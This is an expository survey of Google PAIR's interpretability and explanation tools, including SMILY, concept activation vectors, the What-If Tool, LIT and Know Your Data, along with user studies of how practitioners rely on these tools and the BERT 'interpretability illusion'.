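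The pathologists also used the controls to find out what the algorithm was responding to, although the designers had not set out to explain this. When the search returned something odd, they couldn't tell whether the algorithm had made a mistake or they had missed something, so they cropped out the feature they suspected and searched again. One wanted to remove a second gland from the image for this reason. SMILY never displayed a reason for its results, but people could learn something about it by experimenting. Cai and colleagues saw this kind of experimenting as an alternative to the usual practice of having a machine produce an explanation for the user to read.

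### Patient records, films and photographs

Over the next three years, Google researchers applied CAVs to quite different data. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), a team from Google Research, Google Health and DeepMind, wrote *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* with hospital clinicians in mind. They trained a model on adult patients' intensive-care records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The full dataset covered 47,296 patients.

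The model could use 70,770 features for each hour of a patient's stay, which made ordinary feature attribution hard to read. One attribution method ranked the presence of a patient-warming device first. Both methods tested ranked blood creatinine highly, but doctors use creatinine to define kidney injury, so this told them little about what to do. Mincu and colleagues wanted to offer concepts such as infection or drug toxicity, which combine many measurements and suggest an action.

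A concept in a patient record develops over time, so the team built each CAV from a stretch of the record. For drug toxicity, they matched patients who developed kidney injury after receiving certain common painkillers with patients of similar age, sex and length of stay who developed it without the drugs. They fitted the CAV to the model's activations for both groups in the 24 hours before the injury. The researchers could then track whether the activations for a patient were moving towards the concept, and separately test whether the concept influenced the predicted risk.

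On artificial data with a known answer, the method correctly found which of two concepts drove which outcome. The hospital results were less clear. Antibiotics, which stood in for infection, influenced the predictions, although the classifiers behind that CAV were only 61% to 65% accurate. Painkillers had a small, uneven effect. The team also looked for a "sex" concept, because researchers had reported that an earlier model worked less well for women. They couldn't find a significant one, but they warned that this doesn't prove the model ignores sex.

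All of these are measurements of the model. One clinician assessed the concepts and results, but no group of doctors used the explanations to treat patients or even to predict what the model would do. Mincu and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the explanations would guide treatment or improve patients' health.

In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) studied how a recommender should respond when a viewer wants something "funny". Their recommender gives each viewer and film an embedding and predicts ratings from the dot product. They fitted CAVs to the film embeddings using tags that viewers had attached to films. Each CAV turns a word such as "funny" into a direction the recommender can use, whereas TCAV uses CAVs to help people understand a model.

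Viewers can disagree about "funny" in two ways. They may rank films in the same order but have different thresholds for calling one funny, or they may have different kinds of humour in mind, such as slapstick and dry political satire. Göpfert and colleagues allowed for different thresholds by comparing films only within one person's tags. They trained the CAV to place a film that the person had tagged "funny" above one that the person had tagged with something else. They allowed for different meanings by dividing viewers into groups and fitting a CAV for each group. They then moved each viewer to the group whose CAV best ordered that viewer's films, and repeated the process until it converged.

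They tested this on MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings with tags. They replaced the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" with "funny", so that each viewer had one hidden meaning of the word. A single CAV ordered 70.5% of film pairs correctly, while separate CAVs for each group ordered 87.4% correctly. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra flexibility of separate CAVs. As a control, the team made up a tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which should have nothing to do with taste, and using separate CAVs still raised accuracy on that tag from 50.5% to 59.3%.

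Film comparisons by 100 raters, covering 60 attributes, also supported the idea that people use these words differently. When the team trained CAVs on these comparisons, the correlation between predicted and actual judgments rose from 0.52 with one meaning per word to 0.67 with several.

When someone asks for a funnier film, the recommender moves that person's embedding along the "funny" direction and recommends again. This improved recommendations for simulated users, but no real viewer tried the finished system. In the MovieLens version, the test used the system's own concept activation vector (CAV) for each word as the simulated users' meaning of that word, which Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge gave the system an advantage. They call a study with real users critical.

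In the post *Enabling Creative Expression with Concept Activation Vectors*, Kim and Lentz (2022) introduced Mood Board Search, an open-source tool that lets artists, photographers and image researchers use CAVs to search for visual ideas that are hard to put into words. A user gathers a few images that share a feeling such as "peaceful", and the tool makes a CAV from them and searches a collection for the closest matches. It divides every image in 15 ways, so it can find a good composition inside a larger picture. It can also draw a box around the part that matches best.

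Nord Projects, a design studio that worked on the project, built an Android app on the same idea, *CAV Camera* (2022). The photographer picks one of four concepts made by three artists, or imports a new one, and takes some pictures. The app then looks for the crops that fit the concept best.

The evidence for these tools is mostly what collaborators said about them. Kim and Lentz report that artists valued the chance to "see the world through another person's eyes". The project also won its category at an interaction-design award, according to IxDA's *Mood Board Search* (2023). Neither measures whether people found better pictures than they would have with ordinary search. It isn't obvious how to measure this, since collaborators were often inspired when the model misunderstood their concept. A pathologist who got a similarly unexpected result would have to work out whether it mattered to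 the patient.

In September 2025 Google Labs, Google's experimental arm, released Mixboard, which takes a different approach to mood boards by using AI to help people visualize new ideas (PetaPixel, *Mixboard is Google’s Mood Board Tool That Could Be Useful to Photographers*, 2025).

### PAIR's advice on explanation and trust

PAIR also wrote general advice for people designing AI products. It published the *People + AI Guidebook* on 8 May 2019 and a second edition on 18 May 2021. The first edition was for product managers and user experience designers. More than a quarter of a million people used the guidebook in its first two years, according to *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, Google's tutorial for the second edition.

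Google PAIR's chapter on explanation, *Explainability + Trust*, is largely about keeping users from trusting a system too much or too little. PAIR uses the term "calibrated trust" for relying on a system where it is reliable and using one's own judgment elsewhere. An explanation should help users do this, but it doesn't have to describe the whole system. The tutorial's version of this rule is "Explain for understanding, not completeness".

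One of the chapter's examples is an app that recommends running routes but has no data on which streets are lit. PAIR advises against a message that just tells an evening runner to be careful, because it gives them nothing to act on. The better message says that it is after 6pm and that the recommendations "don't include street light data". The runner may be able to supply what is missing, perhaps from knowing the neighbourhood, and can still rely on the app for things it does have data on, all without knowing how the model ranks routes.

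The amount of explanation should also depend on the stakes. PAIR wants the app to tell a runner recovering from an injury that it chose a route for its gentle slope, even surface and slow pace, and to let the runner change it. A phone camera that adjusts to the light needs no explanation. PAIR thinks software used in criminal sentencing should come with an explanation complete enough for someone else to reproduce the result.

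PAIR is similarly cautious about showing how confident a model is. Few people would act differently if they learned that a prediction was 87% certain instead of 85.8%, and a misleadingly high number could lead them to accept a wrong answer. Designers can show broad categories or a few alternative answers instead, but PAIR advises testing whether any such display helps.

An explanation chosen only for its usefulness may have little to do with what the model did. In the tutorial, an imagined film app explains a recommendation by showing the three most popular reviews, with the words that made them positive highlighted. These could well help someone decide whether to watch the film, but the recommender also learns from viewing histories and ratings, which may be the real reason it suggested the film. That hardly matters to someone choosing what to watch, but it would matter to someone trying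 to find out why the recommender keeps making a particular mistake.

PAIR has continued to revise the Guidebook, and Google presented an updated version with advice on generative AI at its 2024 developer conference, in a session called *People-centered AI*. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) lists five principles from the Guidebook, on user autonomy, real-world behaviour, safety, feedback and helpfulness. None of the headings mentions explanation or trust. Under the safety principle, product teams should protect people as they use a product for more complex tasks, which is closer to ordinary product safety than to fears of losing control of advanced AI.

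### Explaining AI to the public and data to its users

PAIR's AI Explorables are interactive online essays for people who may never build or use a particular model. Dixon and Terry describe one about models that are confident and wrong. It shows that several models can give different percentages for the same handwritten number, and that averaging their answers can produce a more appropriate level of confidence. Another uses saliency maps to look for bias in a dataset, with a warning that subtle or occasional biases are hard to see this way.

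*Data Cards* (2022) proposes a structured document, called a Data Card, that explains a dataset to people who might train or evaluate a model on it. The card covers information they can't get by examining the data itself, such as who collected it and why, including what remains unknown. PAIR and another Google team later turned the method into a free playbook based on the experience of more than 20 teams at the company. The playbook includes 33 group activities for deciding what a card should cover.

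The paper supports Data Cards with two case studies and describes the evidence as "qualitative and anecdotal". Such evidence is reasonable for a new form of documentation, but it doesn't show whether people who read a card choose better data or make fewer mistakes with it.

### Whether tools that people trust improve their decisions

SMILY is the best test of this among Google's tools, because Cai and colleagues recorded the pathologists' diagnoses as well as their opinions. The interface had no significant effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.55) or confidence (*p* = 0.7). If the interface made no difference, an accuracy gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than half the time.

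The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement in usefulness and trust "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy". That claim is too strong for a study in which twelve pathologists made three diagnoses each per interface, or 36 with each interface. If their true accuracy were 60% with one interface and 80% with the other, a simple comparison would miss the difference about half the time, whichever interface was better. Cai and colleagues write that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

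There are still good reasons to think a tool like this could help. In the blind ratings, it found more of what the pathologists were looking for, and comparing relevant cases is a normal part of diagnosis. Surprising results also made some of them reconsider. One pathologist, puzzled that the search kept returning images of a precancerous condition, said, "Now I'm questioning myself!" Trust also matters, because doctors tend to abandon systems they distrust, even ones that would help in other cases. Cai and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that other systems for supporting clinical decisions can reduce errors and improve patients' outcomes.

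The main worry is confirmation bias. Some pathologists felt reassured when each refinement returned more images with the diagnosis they already had in mind. But if a pathologist suspects a more severe grade and moves the slider towards fused glands, a sign of that grade, the search will return more images with fused glands, so the results reflect the request as well as the patient's tissue. One participant noticed this and worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Mincu and colleagues describe a similar danger in research using health records, where a researcher might keep adjusting the examples until the expected concept appears.

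Higher trust could also mean that people rely on a tool more even when it is wrong. Suppose SMILY gave helpful images for 80 of 100 biopsies and misleading ones for the other 20. If pathologists went from relying on it 70% of the time to 90%, whether or not the images were helpful, they would use helpful results in 16 more cases and misleading results in 4 more. On a questionnaire, they would report greater trust. If their trust were calibrated, in PAIR's sense, they would use most of the 16 additional helpful results and avoid the 4 misleading ones.

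To tell these apart, researchers would need to test the tool on cases with known answers, including some it gets wrong, and record when people follow it. Cai and colleagues asked their participants how capable and benevolent the system seemed overall. PAIR similarly suggests testing a confidence display by asking users how much they trust a recommendation, what would increase their trust, and how satisfied they are with the explanation. A misleading explanation could score well on all of these questions.

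## The Language Interpretability Tool and the search for bias in language models

PAIR also built software for the engineers and researchers who make models. Its main tool for them in 2021 and 2022 was the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), a free, open-source program that runs in a web browser. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) organised LIT around three questions: why a model made a particular prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens if someone changes the input in a controlled way. They argued that no single technique answers all three, and that switching between separate tools could take an engineer days.

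### The What-If Tool

LIT grew out of an earlier program for testing models that classify things or predict numbers. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The What-If Tool* that they first intended it for data journalists, activists and civil society groups. But using it required a trained model and a dataset, so in practice the audience was students, data scientists, product managers and others with some experience of machine learning.

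The What-If Tool treats a model as a black box, sending it inputs and displaying its outputs but not the activations in between. People can't always access a model's internals, and in usability studies they disliked writing the extra code needed to view them.

In the paper's running example, a neural network uses census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One person had capital gains of $3,411, and the network's score for "high income" was 0.336. When the user changed the gains to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991. The tool can also find the most similar person in the dataset for whom the model predicts the opposite. By default, it measures the distance between two records *x* and *y* as

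*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| / σᵢ + Σⱼ *p*ⱼ

The first sum covers numerical features, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature *i*. If ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, a seven-year gap adds 0.5. The second sum covers the categories on which the two people differ, such as occupation, and *p*ⱼ is the chance that two records share the same value for category *j*.

The nearest predicted high earner was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. This was surprising, since raising the first person's gains had also led the network to predict a high income. A plot of the score against capital gains showed that the network gave people with small gains a lower score than people with none or with large ones.

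The tool also compares groups of people. A classifier usually turns its score into a decision by applying a threshold, such as 0.5, and the tool can set a separate threshold for each group to satisfy a fairness rule. Demographic parity, for example, requires similar shares of each group to receive the favourable result. For the census models, this meant a lower threshold for women and a higher one for men. Wexler and colleagues note that the rule can still disadvantage a group if the model more often fails to identify its qualified members.

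A group of MIT students used the tool to study stop-and-frisk by the Boston police. They used a dataset of more than 150,000 encounters from 2011 to 2015 to train a model to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person they had stopped. As the students expected, age, gender and race mattered. But for many encounters, the nearest example with the opposite prediction differed only in the date, the time and the officer's identity number, and the students concluded that the officer was the most important input. This raised a question about the department that they had not planned to ask, but the finding is about their model, which could be using the officer's identity as a stand-in for something the records leave out, such as the officer's assignment.

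### How one interface serves many models

Language was harder to handle this way because a sentence has no column for age or income that a user can edit, and language models produce many kinds of output, including labels, summaries and links between words. LIT therefore combines about ten modules, each with its own display or controls.

| Question | What LIT offers |
|---|---|
| Why this prediction? | Saliency maps over the words; displays of the model's attention heads; the probabilities behind the prediction |
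| When does the model perform poorly? | Accuracy and other measures for the whole dataset or any part of it; a table of which labels the model confuses; a map that places examples with similar embeddings close together |
| What happens under a controlled change? | An editor for single examples; generators that swap words, translate a sentence into another language and back, or search for small edits that change the prediction |

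The modules are linked, so if a user selects a cluster of sentences on the map, the metrics module recalculates the model's accuracy for those sentences alone. The user can then open one of the sentences, edit it and compare the two versions side by side.

A system of typed fields lets the same modules work with very different models. Suppose a model has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The engineer declares that the dataset contains two text fields and a label from a fixed list, and that the model takes the two texts and returns a probability for each label. The engineer also names the field that holds the right answer. The accuracy module finds any output of the type "class probabilities", looks up the right answers and computes the score, so it needs no code specific to premises or hypotheses. If the model also returns embeddings, the map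 appears automatically.

To add a new model, an engineer writes a short wrapper with these declarations and a function that returns predictions. This approach is flexible, but LIT has access only to what the wrapper returns, so techniques that manipulate parts of the model directly take more code than they would in a tool built for one software framework. Tenney and colleagues also acknowledged that LIT was not suited to monitoring a model during training, and that the interface could handle only about 10,000 examples at once.

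### Three cases

Tenney and colleagues demonstrated LIT on three models. The first was a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They checked how well it handled negation by searching a standard test collection for sentences containing "not". The model had classified all 56 of them correctly.

A perfect score on 56 sentences is limited evidence, since a model that got one such sentence in 20 wrong would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. The model might also have learned only that "not" is a negative word, which would be enough wherever the review was negative. So the team looked at a single negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Saliency maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Keeping "not" but changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive.

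The second edit is more informative because a model that merely added up negative words should have given "not the worst" a very negative score. The result suggests that the model combined "not" and "worst" roughly as a reader would, at least in this sentence. The edits provide better evidence than the saliency map because they show what the model does when a word changes. The map only gave the team an idea of which words to try.

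The second case was about gender bias in coreference, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to. Tenney and colleagues used Winogender, a set of test sentences that each contain a pronoun, an occupation and another participant. One might read, "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair." The right answer is the technician, whether the pronoun is "she" or "he".

LIT let the team select occupations in which women held fewer than 25% of jobs, according to US labour statistics, and then divide the sentences by pronoun and by correct answer. When the correct answer was the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time. Overall accuracy would have hidden this gap. The sentences come in versions that differ only in the pronoun, so the pronoun must be responsible for the difference.

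That still leaves several explanations open. The model may associate technicians with men, or it may handle "she" badly whatever the occupation. Results for occupations held mostly by women would help to separate these, since a general weakness with "she" should appear there too. But even a full set of these comparisons would describe only the model's behaviour. To find the computation behind it, a researcher would have to identify the activations that carry the association and test the effect of changing them. An engineer may not need to do this before trying a fix. In Google's announcement of the tool, *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, Wexler and Tenney (2020) suggest that a finding like this could lead a team to use MinDiff, a Google training method that penalises differences in a model's scores between groups.

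In the third case, the team looked for the source of an error in a news summary by T5, another Google language model. The summary stated that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT showed that the model had given the word "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point. The team then used the model's embeddings to retrieve the 25 most similar examples from its training data. Those examples contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times.

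Tenney and colleagues took this to suggest that the training data had given the model a strong tendency towards the wrong phrase. That's a reasonable hypothesis, but the search was bound to return similar articles, and articles about cricket captains will contain the word "captain" whether or not they caused the mistake. A firmer test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the error went away. PAIR later worked on methods for measuring the influence of training data. Dixon and Terry reported that these methods could be used to find mislabelled examples, and that removing those examples made models significantly more accurate.

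### Looking for bias in the data

In May 2021, Google introduced another tool, Know Your Data, which researchers could use to look for bias in datasets rather than models. Díaz and Denton (2021), in *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data*, used it to examine COCO Captions, which has more than 300,000 images with five human-written captions each. Both worked on Google's Ethical AI team, and PAIR counted the tool among its own.

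The tool compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. If *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both, the ratio is

*r* = *p*(*a*, *b*) / [*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)]

A ratio of 1 means no association. "Attractive" appeared with words such as "man" and "boy" 12 times, against about 60 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.2. With words such as "woman" and "girl", the ratio was 2.62. Captions about cooking and shopping mentioned women more often than men, while captions about skateboarding and surfing mentioned men more often.

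These numbers could come from the choice of pictures or from the way annotators described them. If the collection has too few pictures of men cooking, its owners can add some. But that won't change how annotators describe the women in the pictures, so Díaz and Denton also recommended looking at the instructions for writing captions.

The word counts can also mislead. Díaz and Denton found that captions rarely described people as old, particularly captions that mentioned physical activities. When they opened the images whose captions contained both "old" and "running", none showed older people, and several showed locomotives. The tool links each count to its images, which made the mistake easy to catch.

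Know Your Data never grew into a general tool. It supported only a few image datasets when it was introduced, and the ecosyste.ms record of its code lists the last change in October 2022 and marks the project as archived.

### From language models to prompts

LIT lasted longer, partly because it took over work that the What-If Tool had done. According to PAIR's *Releases*, the tool's version notes, version 0.4 added preliminary support for tables and images, separate thresholds for different groups, and a choice of fairness rules. It also added TCAV, so users could test a model for a concept in the same window where they examined its errors. Version 0.5, released in December 2022, renamed LIT the Learning Interpretability Tool because it no longer dealt only with language, and raised the practical limit from about 10,000 examples to 100,000.

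By then, many developers had stopped training their own classifiers and were writing prompts for large language models. They usually couldn't alter the model, so they needed to debug the instructions and worked examples in their prompts. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) extended LIT to this task in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*. The user selects part of the model's answer, and LIT highlights the earlier text that most influenced it.

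The calculation resembles the simple saliency map for images. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as an embedding. If *s* is the model's score for the selected part of the answer and *e*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i*, the two methods on offer give token *i* the importance

‖∂*s*/∂*e*ᵢ‖ or (∂*s*/∂*e*ᵢ) · *e*ᵢ

The first is the length of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the token's embedding. The second also takes the embedding into account and can be negative. Because a prompt may contain thousands of tokens, LIT can add up the values for each word, sentence or paragraph. This makes long prompts readable, but it can also make a long passage look important just because it has more tokens.

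In one example, a developer writes a prompt for an app that recommends dishes. The app tells someone who can't eat eggs that a quiche is "worth trying". LIT highlights a line in one of the prompt's worked examples that says onion soup contains onions, which the customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, evidently because of a copying error. The developer corrects it and reruns the prompt to check. The highlighting is useful if it leads the developer to the faulty line, even if the highlighted words are an imperfect account of how the model reached its answer.

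In a less successful example from the same paper, a model got a school mathematics problem wrong, and LIT's map showed its attention spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt. The developer removed some annotations that seemed to be interfering. The new map was concentrated on the right numbers, as the developer had hoped, but the model still got the sum wrong. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most methods of this type "do not causally predict model behavior" and describe them as useful heuristics. Other researchers have tested saliency methods on text more systematically.

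Version 1.3 of LIT added support for Google's Gemini models and several open models run on Google's cloud service. The most recent version, 1.3.1, came out on 20 December 2024 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024). In 2026, the project's home page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still described LIT as a research project under active development by a small team and "not an official Google product". Google nevertheless recommended it to outside developers in its documentation, *Prompt debugging with LIT*.

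It is harder to tell how many people use LIT. *lit-nlp*, a page of software statistics on ecosyste.ms, recorded 6,641 downloads in one month of 2026, but only two other packages and six code repositories that depend on LIT. Automated systems can account for many downloads, and the number of dependents matters less for a program that people open in a browser than for one they build into other software. These figures also don't measure whether users understand their models better.

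### How practitioners use and misuse interpretability tools

The What-If Tool's creators reported cases in which it helped users find bugs. A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples and saw that a feature that should have mattered a good deal had no effect on any of the predictions they examined. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in live use. A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement and found that faulty code had swapped patients' first and last readings in the older version's data. The usual error rates had looked fine because the same code had prepared the test data.

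These are successes, since both bugs had gone unnoticed before. But the tool's creators chose the cases, and they don't report how often people missed a bug when looking at similar plots. To measure that, researchers have to plant bugs themselves.

*Interpreting Interpretability*, presented in April 2020, describes a study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Michigan, who did not use Google's tools. They gave 11 data scientists either SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, or a model designed to be interpretable, with plots of how it used each feature. They asked the participants to examine a model that predicted income from census data. The task involved six common problems, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, as a careless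 analyst might do with missing values. This made predicted income jump at 38.

Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

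In a follow-up survey of 197 people, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they weren't ignoring the explanations altogether. But they were neither significantly less willing to deploy the model nor significantly more likely to voice suspicions about it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

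*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, did include the What-If Tool. It randomly assigned 119 practitioners to one of four interpretability tools or to a control group without one. The control group could write their own code to investigate the model, and everyone could open hints. Participants then answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Those with the What-If Tool spent an average of 4.6 minutes on the questions and got 41.7% right, while the control group spent 19.7 minutes and got 59.2% right. Despite the tool's interactive features, its users did no better than people who saw only fixed plots, and they reported working harder.

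Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the tendency to settle for an answer that seems good enough. A ready-made explanation lets people stop early, whereas people who have to write code learn about the data as they work. The scores suggest a worse problem, because the What-If Tool group's answers were close to what random guessing would produce. Each question had five possible answers, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so guessing would score 40%. The group chose 21 accurate answers, 75 plausible ones (some of them correct) and 19 that were neither, while guessing would give about 23, 69 and 23. The participants may have found the tool so burdensome, as one of them called it, that they gave up on the task.

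Recruitment may be part of the reason. The researchers advertised on social media and gave each participant a $25 gift card, which could attract people who want to finish quickly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), including Kaur, had to abandon their first round of recruits from public forums. Most knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Careless participants can't fully explain the 2024 result, because random assignment should have spread them across all the groups. But the experiment may better reflect how people hurry through an unfamiliar task than how engineers examine a model they are responsible for.

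Experience also affects how people use explanations. Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore data on *Titanic* passengers with SHAP. The novices tended to follow the plots. The experts formed hypotheses first and consulted the plots selectively, which kept them from relying too much on the explanations but made some of them rigid. The novices scored slightly higher on questions about the results, 80.9% against 74.2%, though the groups were too small for that gap to mean much. In the What-If Tool's success stories, people worked like the experts. The researcher who found the missing feature already expected it to matter, and so had reason to check the code when a plot showed a flat line.

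## The interpretability illusion found in BERT

Experienced researchers can also settle on an explanation too early, as members of PAIR found when they looked for concepts in single neurons of BERT. Mechanistic interpretability teams were doing the same in other networks. A common method was to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and see what they have in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at which sentences most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top results asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to stand for song titles. But when they ran sentences from Wikipedia through the same model, the top results were dated events, including an RAF pilot ramming a German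 bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Each set of sentences suggested a clear meaning, and someone who looked at only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt it. The team, which included Viégas and Wattenberg, called this an interpretability illusion.

### Neurons and random directions

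Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT to find out how common the illusion was. Two of the datasets came from Wikipedia, one from Quora and one from online novels. BERT puts a special marker before each sentence, and the researchers used the final layer's vector at that marker as the sentence's embedding. They called each of the vector's 768 positions a neuron.

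If *e* is a sentence's embedding, a neuron's activation is *e · v*, where *v* has a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else. Replacing *v* with a random vector gives the sentence's score along a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons.

Annotators then looked for shared properties in sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. A set held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random from a dataset. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of set they were judging.

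| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators weren't just inventing patterns. But the patterns depended heavily on the dataset. Across the four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after grouping those that meant the same thing.

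The result for random directions is more damaging. Nobody would expect training to assign a particular concept to a randomly chosen direction, yet the patterns for random directions were as strong as those for neurons, covering about seven of the top ten sentences in both cases. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also warned that methods that look for concepts in directions, including those used to measure or reduce bias, could have unintended effects if applied to sentence models without checking several datasets. TCAV is one such method for image models.

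### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its embedding. The datasets therefore occupy different regions of the embedding space, and the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each dataset.

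That explains why the patterns differ. To explain why there are patterns at all, the researchers pointed to BERT's tendency to give similar sentences similar embeddings. Sentences that lie close together at the edge of a dataset are therefore likely to be about the same thing.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and a neuron's activation is the first. The second number is near 1 for Quora questions and near 9 for Wikipedia sentences. Questions about songs cluster around (8, 1), sentences about dated events cluster around (8, 9), and all other text has a lower first number. The questions that activate the neuron most will all be about songs, and the Wikipedia sentences that activate it most will all be about dated events. But increasing the first number from an arbitrary starting point won't generally lead to more and more text about either topic.

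Bolukbasi and colleagues call clusters like these local concepts. A global concept becomes steadily more common along some direction, from any starting point. If the word "can" grew more frequent towards the right among both the questions and the Wikipedia sentences, that would suggest a global concept. If this happened only among the questions, the concept would be dataset-level. A neuron could therefore encode a global concept even if its top ten questions had nothing obvious in common except songs.

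To look for global and dataset-level concepts, the researchers took 915 words and word pieces that were common in all four datasets. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets, so most of these trends were specific to some of the data.

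Some directions seem to be global, though. About 1.6% of the combinations rose in all four datasets or fell in all four, compared with roughly 0.06% expected from the rates within each dataset if the datasets were unrelated. The words that followed such trends for the most neurons were ordinary ones, such as "can", "is" and "that", which give little idea of what the concepts might be.

The researchers also tested whether the annotators were mostly seeing local concepts. They measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full embedding space. If the pattern comes from a cluster, the two sets of similarities should look alike. They compared the histograms *h*₁ and *h*₂ with the score

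*L* = Σᵢ min(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*)) / Σᵢ max(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*))

which is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for ones that don't overlap. It averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't, a statistically significant difference. But both scores are close to zero. They suggest that clusters play a part, and are weaker support for the paper's conclusion that the patterns come primarily from them.

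A few odd sentences also ranked at the top for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of all top places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions.

The remaining cause was the annotators. One reported 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and another reported 1.6, so some of the patterns probably depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

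This was a small study of one model. Bolukbasi and colleagues concentrated on the final layer and looked only informally at layers 2 and 7. Their counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, which suggests that annotators judged 25 sets of top sentences, rather than 25 neurons in each of the four datasets. The average of 2.5 patterns may therefore be based on fewer neurons than it seems. They also didn't alter any activations to see how BERT's output changed, so they could not tell what BERT used neuron 221 for.

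### How mechanistic researchers responded

Anthropic's interpretability team took up the warning in June 2022 in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which cited the BERT study twice. The team changed the design of a language model to make its neurons easier to interpret, which they hoped would help with both current and future safety problems. They also thanked Wattenberg for conversations that had clarified their thinking.

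Even so, Elhage and colleagues' main measure relied on the kind of evidence that the BERT study had questioned. An evaluator spent a minute or two looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, and marked the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. With the new design, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in all but the largest model. Elhage and colleagues described these judgments as preliminary, and later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to others when weakly active.

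They had better evidence for some neurons in a model with only one layer. One neuron fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and symbols. The model's weights showed that this neuron also made similar strings more likely to come next. This tied the neuron's apparent meaning to its effect on the output, which the BERT study had not tried to do.

The two groups also used the word "neuron" differently. Elhage and colleagues meant a unit in an MLP, the part of each transformer layer that applies a fixed non-linear function to each unit separately. They described the BERT study as a warning about these units, and Vijayakumar (2022), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, included it among seven papers on them. But Bolukbasi and colleagues examined positions in a layer's output vector. According to Elhage and colleagues, these positions have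 no special status, because one could rotate the whole vector and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing what the model does.

If so, it is less surprising that random directions did as well as neurons in BERT. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who did not cite the BERT study, found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that positions in the vector passed between layers of another language model were also no more interpretable than random directions. The question is still open for MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, which researchers had adopted largely because neurons seemed so hard to interpret.

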